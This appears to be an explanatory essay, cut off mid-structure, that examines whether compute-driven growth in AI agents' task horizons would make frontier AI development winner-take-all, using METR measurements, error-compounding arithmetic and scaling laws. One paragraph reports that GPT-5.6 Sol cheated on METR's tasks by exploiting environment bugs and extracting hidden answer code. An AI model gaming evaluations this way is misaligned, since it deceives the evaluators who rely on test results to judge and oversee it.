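# Would longer task horizons from more compute make frontier AI development winner-take-all?

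## The argument and the terms it uses

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Making such a model takes enormous computing power, and running it for customers takes additional computing power. Increasingly, these companies sell their models as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, writing code and using other software with little human help. A common measure of an agent is its task horizon, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it, however long the agent takes.

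Task horizons grew from seconds in 2019 to hours by 2026, and an economic argument builds on that growth. It concludes that frontier AI development, the business of making the best models there are, will end with a single developer owning the market. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. More computing power gives an agent a longer task horizon. This holds only if a lower rate of mistakes per step really does stretch the tasks that an agent can finish.
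2. The gain is exponential: each equal addition of compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The measured relation between compute and horizon can confirm or refute this.
3. Longer horizons are worth much more money. That depends on whether customers keep paying for ever longer tasks, or want only enough reliability on the tasks they already have.
4. The best-funded developer can always buy more compute than anyone else. What a leading system costs, how many firms can carry that cost and whether a lead pays for its own extension all bear on this.
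5. Rivals cannot copy the result. The test is how soon, and how cheaply, followers reach the capability that the leader had some months earlier.
6. So one developer wins. Here the check is the record of the leading developers since horizons began to lengthen.

Researchers began debating parts of this question in 2025. Sinha and colleagues showed how small gains in accuracy on each step compound into much longer tasks, while Gundlach and colleagues argued that developers on a small fixed budget catch up with the biggest spenders in the long run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference to the choice of measure. Leaders and followers both approach 100% when measured by success rate, but task horizon has no upper limit, so the gap between them can keep growing. Hans Gundlach co-wrote both this paper and the convergence paper it qualifies, so the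 two don't represent opposing camps.

### What winning would mean

"Winner-take-all" means a lasting outcome in which one developer has the best system and nearly all the revenue, and rivals cannot afford to match that system. Any of these three conditions can occur without the others.

If most customers want their invoices sorted or their routine code written, and a cheaper agent does that well enough, a developer whose agent is always the best in the world collects only a modest share of the money. Conversely, a slight lead can win the whole sum when payment depends only on rank. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best on some measure.

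Low revenue does not always force a firm to exit, because investors or a profitable parent company can cover its losses for years. Even a firm with most of the revenue cannot charge what a monopolist would if competitors could match its system the next year. In its strongest form, the argument requires that the lead lasts, that it brings in most of the revenue, and that the lack of revenue pushes the other firms out. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the whole argument. Fogelson and colleagues describe the current market as an oligopoly, meaning that a few firms share it.

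### How METR measures a task horizon

Most of the data on horizons comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to convert data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for simulating financial trades by writing custom code for graphics processors.

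Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, then attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts; for 21 tasks the researchers had no human times and estimated them. Next the AI agents tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Finally, for each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

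p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are parameters fitted for that agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% task horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

That steepness matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use the agent. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points put β at about 0.8 (using natural logarithms). On the resulting curve, GPT-5 would have roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task, and its horizon at 99% reliability would be about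 half a minute. The 99% figure is an extrapolation and deserves little trust. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every two-hour job. The METR page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task in METR's sense is one where each step depends on what came before, as in debugging a complicated system. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

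METR measures task length by the hours taken by people who start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own software, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes an insider two hours may therefore take an outsider ten or more.

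### The trend, and where the readings give out

Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. The table takes its GPT-2 value from Kwa and colleagues and its later values from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which collected them from METR's chart.

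| Model | Release | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

(The figure for GPT-5 is higher than the 2 hours 17 minutes above because METR had changed its task set.)

The estimate in the last row is much less certain than it looks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the 14 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, a doubling every 3.4 months. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of the interval instead, the doubling time is nearly five months, and if it is at the top, about two. Any sudden acceleration inferred from the newest point on the chart is therefore mostly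 noise.

The measurements are noisy because METR needs many tasks that an agent fails to locate the task length at which it fails half the time, and the best agents now fail very few. Only five of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had timed humans on just 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the others. So when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours" in the spring of 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

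METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks in June and found that it exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any earlier public model. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. That scoring decision alone changes the estimate by a factor of 24, or between four and five doublings. METR endorses neither estimate. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

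These problems affect the slope of the trend less than one might fear. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. It remains unclear whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the doubling time wrong too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a separate statistical study, found that human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, so a doubling in that range is not the same amount of progress as a doubling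 elsewhere.

METR has since updated the chart. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

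Company data from the same month point in a similar direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the success rate of the company's agents in October at 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which the agents succeed half the time on this work is therefore a few hours at most, well below the horizons on METR's chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that the benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He has a point about messy work, but part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, tasks that take them two to four hours could take METR's outsiders a day or more. In any case, the premise that longer horizons are worth more money concerns the horizon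 on paid work, to which METR's chart is only a rough guide.

### Compute, and why a trend in time is not a trend in compute

Compute is the number of operations that computers perform for some purpose. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run the finished model on a task. An agent uses more inference compute when it reasons at length or tries several approaches. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become products. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. For example, if a dollar buys one and a half times as many operations next year, and better algorithms and data make each operation three times as productive, a developer with a flat budget will have four and a half times as much effective compute.

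METR's chart plots horizon against release date, not against any of these. Its vertical scale is logarithmic, so a straight line shows that horizons grow exponentially with time. The winner-take-all argument depends on the much stronger claim that they grow exponentially with compute.

If the horizon doubles every d months and compute doubles every c months, then after t months the horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d) and compute by 2^(t/c). Eliminating t shows that the horizon grows in proportion to compute raised to the power c/d. Under this power law, multiplying compute by ten always multiplies the horizon by the same factor, but adding a fixed amount of compute raises it by a smaller factor each time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, inferred this relationship from the steady growth of both quantities between 2019 and 2025.

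Suppose the horizon doubled with every fixed addition of compute, and compute grew fourfold a year. The yearly additions would also grow fourfold, so the doubling time would shrink to a quarter of its length each year. A doubling time of seven months would fall to less than two months after one year and about two weeks after two. Nothing like this happened between 2019 and 2025. Kwa and colleagues tried a hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, but an exponential in time fitted much better. Even the speed-up since 2024 is far smaller than this calculation predicts. The premise that the horizon grows exponentially with compute, taken literally, is therefore probably false. Under a power law, the biggest spender would still be ahead, but it would have to keep multiplying its spending to keep multiplying its horizon.

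The calendar trend also cannot show how much of the progress came from compute, since algorithms, data and the tools around the models improved over the same years. In a recent case, METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and concluded, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that scores on a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and credited most of the acceleration to AI's own help with the research. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, according to a note at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration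 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

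## From fewer errors per step to longer tasks

The winner-take-all argument begins with some arithmetic about mistakes. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent makes a fatal mistake in each step with probability e, and the steps are independent of one another. The agent completes the task only if it gets through every step, so its chance of success is

(1 − e)^n

Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives the task horizon, counted in steps:

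n = ln q / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln q / e

The approximation works because ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e when e is small.

| Step error rate | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

At any given success rate, the horizon is proportional to 1/e, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same gain in accuracy therefore lengthens the horizon far more for an agent that is already accurate. Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 51% lengthens the horizon by 3%, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% doubles it.

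*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this result to argue against the view that larger models are no longer worth their cost. An agent with 50% accuracy per step has a horizon of one step. To reach horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, it needs accuracies of 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, so each doubling takes a smaller improvement than the one before. Over the same period, a test of short questions would show progress slowing toward a halt.

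How much this helps a leading developer depends on the length of the job. Suppose the leader's agent fails in 0.1% of steps and a rival's in 0.2%, so the leader's horizon is twice as long. On a ten-step job, the two agents succeed 99% and 98% of the time, and few customers would notice the difference. On a 693-step job, they succeed 50% and 25% of the time.

### What grows exponentially and what doesn't

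*Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same case in terms of compute. It argues that scaling is still worth the cost because the economic benefits come mainly from long tasks, where success improves "exponentially". Some people had concluded that scaling would soon stop being worth the cost, because earlier research found that each further point of accuracy on short questions takes exponentially more data and compute.

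The commenter nostalgebraist objected to that word. If x is the accuracy per step and a task has k steps, the success rate is x^k, which is a polynomial in x. An exponential would have x in the exponent. The commenter then fixed the success rate at a cutoff c and solved for the longest feasible task, k = log c / log x, which does grow faster than linearly as x rises. The post's author agreed that "faster-than-linearly" was the intended claim.

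The confusion is understandable because the success rate does fall exponentially as a task gets longer. But the horizon is proportional to 1/e, where e is the error rate per step, so it grows hyperbolically as errors fall. Sinha and colleagues correctly call this growth hyperbolic in their proposition, although they also claim exponential improvements in their abstract. For the horizon to grow exponentially with any variable, such as time, money or compute, the error rate has to shrink exponentially with that same variable. Under the basic model, METR's trend implies that errors per step have halved every time the horizon doubled.

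How errors respond to compute has to be measured, because the arithmetic doesn't determine it. Accuracy can't keep rising by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute, since it would pass 100%. Nostalgebraist suggested instead using the logit of accuracy x, ln(x / (1 − x)), which has no ceiling. If the logit rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the horizon follows a power law in compute when accuracy is close to 100%.

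### A long task with nothing to work out

To test whether real models follow the formula, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that takes hardly any intelligence. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the total. The dictionary provided all the knowledge required and the sequence of words provided the plan, so the model could only make mistakes in execution.

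They tested this on seven models that anyone can download and run: Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. To fail in half of its runs by turn 15, it must have averaged an error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

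Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains showed no sign of slowing, though Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family. This is encouraging evidence for the compute argument, because the extra size helped even though most of the smaller models already knew everything the task required. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but got worse when they also had to keep track of a total from turn to turn.

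Contrary to the basic model, accuracy also declined over the course of a run. One possible cause is the growing length of the conversation. Another is its content. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, so earlier wrong answers could make later ones more likely. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote each conversation's history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no wrong answers, accuracy still dropped somewhat, but less in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, and using a larger model did not prevent this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

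The effect disappeared in Qwen3 thinking models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Asking a Gemma model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their totals helped Gemma only until the extra text filled the space it had for the conversation, and the thinking models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

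Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could handle no more than six words. The table shows the results for four leading models that think, and the step error rate each result implies under the basic model.

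| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.186% |

GPT-5 got 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its accuracy per step was less than 0.2 percentage points higher. These figures come from only 20 to 50 runs per model. Adding up a list is also an unusual long task, because in principle a model can do all the additions in parallel.

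Keeping a running total is also a poor proxy for a day's work, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Each turn has exactly one right answer, and their score gives no credit for mistakes the model later corrects. They also read records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though that count depends on how they read each case.

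### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that agents repair

On other tasks, the problem seems harder to fix. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed failed attempts to 11 models working on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10 to 20%, and neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself fully removed the effect. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), strong proprietary models lost an average of 36% of their accuracy on a coding task after five turns containing their own mistakes.

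Part of the difference may come from the tasks. The thinking models in the running-total experiment never referred back to their earlier answers and so could ignore them, but an agent that has spent hours on a program has to build on what it wrote.

A failed attempt can also make a model more likely to repeat its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that had just issued a faulty command to a piece of software and received an error message. All six became more likely to issue the same command again. In 19% of cases, the most probable continuation was an exact copy of the faulty command, compared with 0% before the failure.

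Against all this, agents do repair a good many of their mistakes. If an agent makes mistakes at a rate m per step and repairs a share r of them, only the remainder is fatal. The step error rate is then e = m(1 − r), and the 50% horizon becomes

n ≈ 0.693 / (m(1 − r))

An agent that repairs half its mistakes has twice the horizon of one that repairs none. Raising r, the share of mistakes repaired, from 50% to 75% doubles the horizon again, even if the agent makes mistakes as often as before. A developer can therefore lengthen the horizon by reducing mistakes or by repairing more of them, but only the first shows up as higher accuracy on short questions.

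In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues measured the repair rate in 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and office software. The agents made 1,403 errors and fixed 725 of them without help. They fixed 33% of errors on web tasks and 55% on desktop tasks, where the rate ranged from 46% to 66% across three models. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps. In the formula, a repair rate of 19% lengthens the horizon by a factor of 1.2, and a rate of 55% lengthens it by a factor of 2.2.

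Even an uncorrected error doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took chains of reasoning that had led to a right answer, corrupted one step, and had the model continue from there. Only 28% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. In 27% the model corrected the step, and in the other 45% it reached the right answer without any visible correction.

Whether an agent recovers from an error seems to depend a good deal on outside feedback. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process and number several hundred ledger entries. When Serval raised one of the model's numbers by ten without telling it, the model continued from the wrong count in all 20 runs. When each new message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again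 in all 20 runs. In software, tests and error messages can provide similar feedback. Much other work lacks such checks, so a repair rate measured on software may overstate how often agents recover elsewhere.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also reports that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5, with a base accuracy of 66%, fixed 27% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with a base accuracy of 94%, fixed only 17%. Perhaps the errors a strong model still makes are the difficult ones. If so, models fix a smaller share of their errors as they make fewer of them, and the horizon grows more slowly than the drop in errors would suggest.

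### Skills that an agent doesn't have

An agent will always fail a task that requires something it does not know how to do, however few slips it makes. Suppose this is true of one task in five, whatever the length. The chance of success is then 0.8 × (1 − e)^n. The 50% horizon is about a third shorter but still proportional to 1/e. There is no 90% horizon, because even an agent that never slips can't succeed more than 80% of the time. If long tasks are more likely than short ones to require a missing skill, the 50% horizon may also have a limit that reducing slips cannot raise.

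METR's data contain a strong hint of this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* looked at repeated runs of the same AI on the same task. If the outcome depended only on task length and luck, about 60% of these sets of runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures). The actual figure is 83%. This doesn't prove that skills are missing, because some of the unanimous sets are successes and tasks of equal length may differ in how error-prone they are. But it does mean that retrying a failed task helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With an independent 50% chance on each attempt, at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the AI instead always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half, it solves no more tasks with three attempts than with one.

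### The half-life of an agent

In a real task it is rarely clear what counts as a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by using minutes of human working time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays with task length t as a radioactive isotope decays with time:

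P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where T, the 50% task horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The half-life model has only one parameter per agent, so it predicts fixed ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, the 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. He judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, and called for a statistical test.

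The pattern fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. They may have been better at repairing their mistakes, and the average may also have mixed strong and weak performers.

When a test came, it went against him. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant rate after another analyst had fitted a more flexible curve to the same data:

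P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. When k is 1, the risk per minute is constant and the curve is Ord's original. When k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The value of k makes a large difference at high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes if k is 1, and about 37 seconds if k is 0.6. Ord warned that the data can't settle which curve is right that far from the middle of the curve.

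Ord raised a further problem in a 2025 footnote. If half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, the overall success rate drops to 47% on one-hour tasks, then only to 44% on two-hour tasks. The risk of failure per minute appears to fall as tasks get longer, though it is constant within every task, because the agent already fails nearly all of the error-prone tasks at one hour.

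This difficulty is general. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, for most of the success curves METR fits to its newer data, the same curve could arise whether the risk of failure stays constant, falls or rises during a task. The estimates of 0.6 therefore don't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

An agent that has to complete the same task in two separate runs takes the same risks twice, as if its error rate had doubled. In the basic model, this halves the horizon. Zhao's estimates for frontier models imply a much smaller reduction. For the median model in each dataset, requiring two successes shortens the horizon by a factor of about 1.4 in METR's January 2026 data and 1.3 in the older data. Zhao also cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that requiring four successes out of four shortens the horizon by a factor of 2.3 to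 2.4, averaged over models, compared with the factor of 4 predicted by the basic model.

One explanation is that the risk of failure rises during a task, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes. Zhao found some evidence of this for five frontier models in the older data, and no evidence that the risk falls for any model. In the newer data, the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with real people. Another explanation is that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for humans. Telling the two apart would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Runs of the same task may also fail together for a shared technical reason, which would make the cut look smaller than it is.

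If the estimates are roughly right, the horizon grows more slowly than 1/e as errors fall. A tenfold drop in errors would make the horizon 2.5 to 4 times longer, and a developer would have to cut errors by a factor of three to six to double it. The compounding that Sinha and colleagues describe would be weaker but still present. However, this calculation compares an agent with a more careful version of itself. A new model also has new skills, so it sometimes completes tasks that its predecessor always failed, and that part of the growth in horizons doesn't come from fewer slips.

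## How task horizon grows with compute

Suppose an agent has a task horizon of one hour with one unit of compute and two hours with two units. Very different curves pass through those two points.

| Relation | Horizon in hours with C units of compute | 4 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(C − 1) | 8 | 512 |
| Power law | C | 4 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₂ C | 3 | 4.3 |
| Growth without limit | 2 / (3 − C) | unlimited | unlimited |

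On the last curve, the horizon grows without limit before compute reaches three units. The winner-take-all argument assumes the exponential curve, where ten times the compute gives 512 times the horizon.

METR's chart helps to choose between the curves because the compute behind the largest models has also grown exponentially. Under a power law, H = a · C^γ, if compute C grows by a factor of g every year, the horizon H grows by a factor of g^γ, which gives the straight line on METR's chart. The exponent γ is the horizon elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1%.

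The other curves fit worse. A logarithmic relation would add the same number of minutes to the horizon every year. If the horizon had grown that way from almost nothing in 2019 to 12 hours in early 2026, it would have been around seven hours in 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was four minutes. An exponential relation would make the doubling time shrink every year, and on the last curve the horizon would become infinite on a specific date.

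Hyperbolic and double-exponential growth are easy to confuse because both outrun any exponential in time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out the difference for AI capability in general. If a quantity H grows at a rate proportional to H^r, with r above 1, it reaches infinity in finite time. If it grows at a rate proportional to H · log H, it rises double-exponentially but stays finite on every date. A horizon that is exponential in compute, with compute exponential in time, grows in the second way. So even taken literally, the premise of the winner-take-all argument doesn't imply that the horizon ever becomes infinite.

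People also call the returns to compute logarithmic when they measure progress with a capability index. Fogelson and colleagues cite work by Ho and colleagues in which such an index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. This is consistent with a power law for horizons, because the same progress can add a fixed number of points to the index and multiply the horizon by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in compute.

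### From compute to loss, and from loss to errors

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The loss measures how badly the model does this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this scaling law for the lowest loss that C operations of training compute can achieve:

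L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. The first term, the reducible loss, is about 0.20 at 10^24 operations, 0.14 at 10^25 and 0.10 at 10^26, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about 30%.

Fogelson and colleagues convert loss to errors by treating the reducible loss R as the negative logarithm of the chance of getting one token right. If an answer takes T tokens, and each is an independent draw, the model gets them all right with probability exp(−R · T). When R · T is small, the chance of an error is about R · T, so it is proportional to R. Halving the error rate therefore means halving the reducible loss, which takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90 times the compute. Since the horizon is roughly the inverse of the step error rate, its elasticity with respect to compute is also 0.155 by this derivation.

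These figures depend heavily on the exponent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an earlier law with an exponent of about 0.054, under which halving the loss would require about 375,000 times the compute. Part of the difference may be that the earlier formula does not include a minimum loss, so it does not separate the loss that can be reduced from the loss that cannot.

Even with an elasticity of 0.155, the loss law predicts much slower progress than METR measured. Gundlach and colleagues assume that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.8 each year, so effective compute grows 14-fold a year. At that rate, the horizon would double every 20 months, but METR found that it doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

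The step from loss to errors is probably the least reliable. Taken literally, the formula gives a model trained with 10^26 operations about one chance in 20,000 of producing 100 tokens without an error, yet current models write far longer programs that work. Much of the loss presumably comes from harmless differences in wording. A model that predicts "large" where the author wrote "big" has a higher loss, but that difference wouldn't ruin a task. Predictions of the few tokens that decide whether a task succeeds may improve much faster than predictions of the average token.

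### Linking compute to horizon directly

Whitfill and colleagues left loss out of their theory and assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

H = F(A · C)

C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. They make no assumption about the shape of F beyond smoothness. For the algorithms, they borrow a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

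dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute that a company spends on experiments. λ sets how much additional experiments speed up research, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Researchers don't appear in the equation because the model treats experiments as the bottleneck. This assumption rules out a runaway in which AI systems keep improving the algorithms without more compute.

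Differentiating the first equation gives

growth of H = γ · (growth of C + growth of A)

When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of A settles within months at λ/β times the growth of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth of H = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. With λ and β fixed, γ must have been constant too, and only a power law has a constant elasticity. The equation also implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues find that the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead of 50% in a version that includes researchers and uses estimates for OpenAI.

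The problem with this derivation is that any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will appear to be related by a power law, whether or not they are connected. A better test compares models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues found two families of such models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

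They then plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute and fitted lines with a shared slope to 30 data points. Each point is a model paired with a benchmark, so several can come from the same model. The shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation within the groups (an R-squared of 0.906).

But the points level off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the R-squared to 0.949 and gave an elasticity of about 0.454. Doubling the horizon would then take 4.6 times the compute instead of 90 times.

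Some of the flattening remained, and a more flexible curve, whose elasticity falls as compute rises, fitted slightly better still, with an R-squared of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the evidence as decisive because it comes from only two model families. If the flattening is real and continues among the largest models, the leader gains a smaller advantage each time it multiplies its budget by the same factor.

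### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation to forecast horizons from OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press. Those projections show growth slowing from about 2028. If the old trend continued, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. At 80% success, the slowdown would delay the one-month horizon by seven years.

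The slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Models reach the one-week horizon at 50% success two years late under the plain power law, but seven years late if the elasticity falls as it seemed to in the Llama and Qwen data.

The projected dates now look inaccurate. Starting from the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every four months would bring a working month of about 170 hours by the middle of 2027. The speed-up from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time is also a problem for the theory, because it means that the horizon's growth rate rose by 75%. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, then compute growth should also have risen by 75%, unless one of the model's constants has changed. At Anthropic, the one company that METR examined closely, faster growth in training compute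 did not cause the recent acceleration.

### Why the estimated slopes disagree

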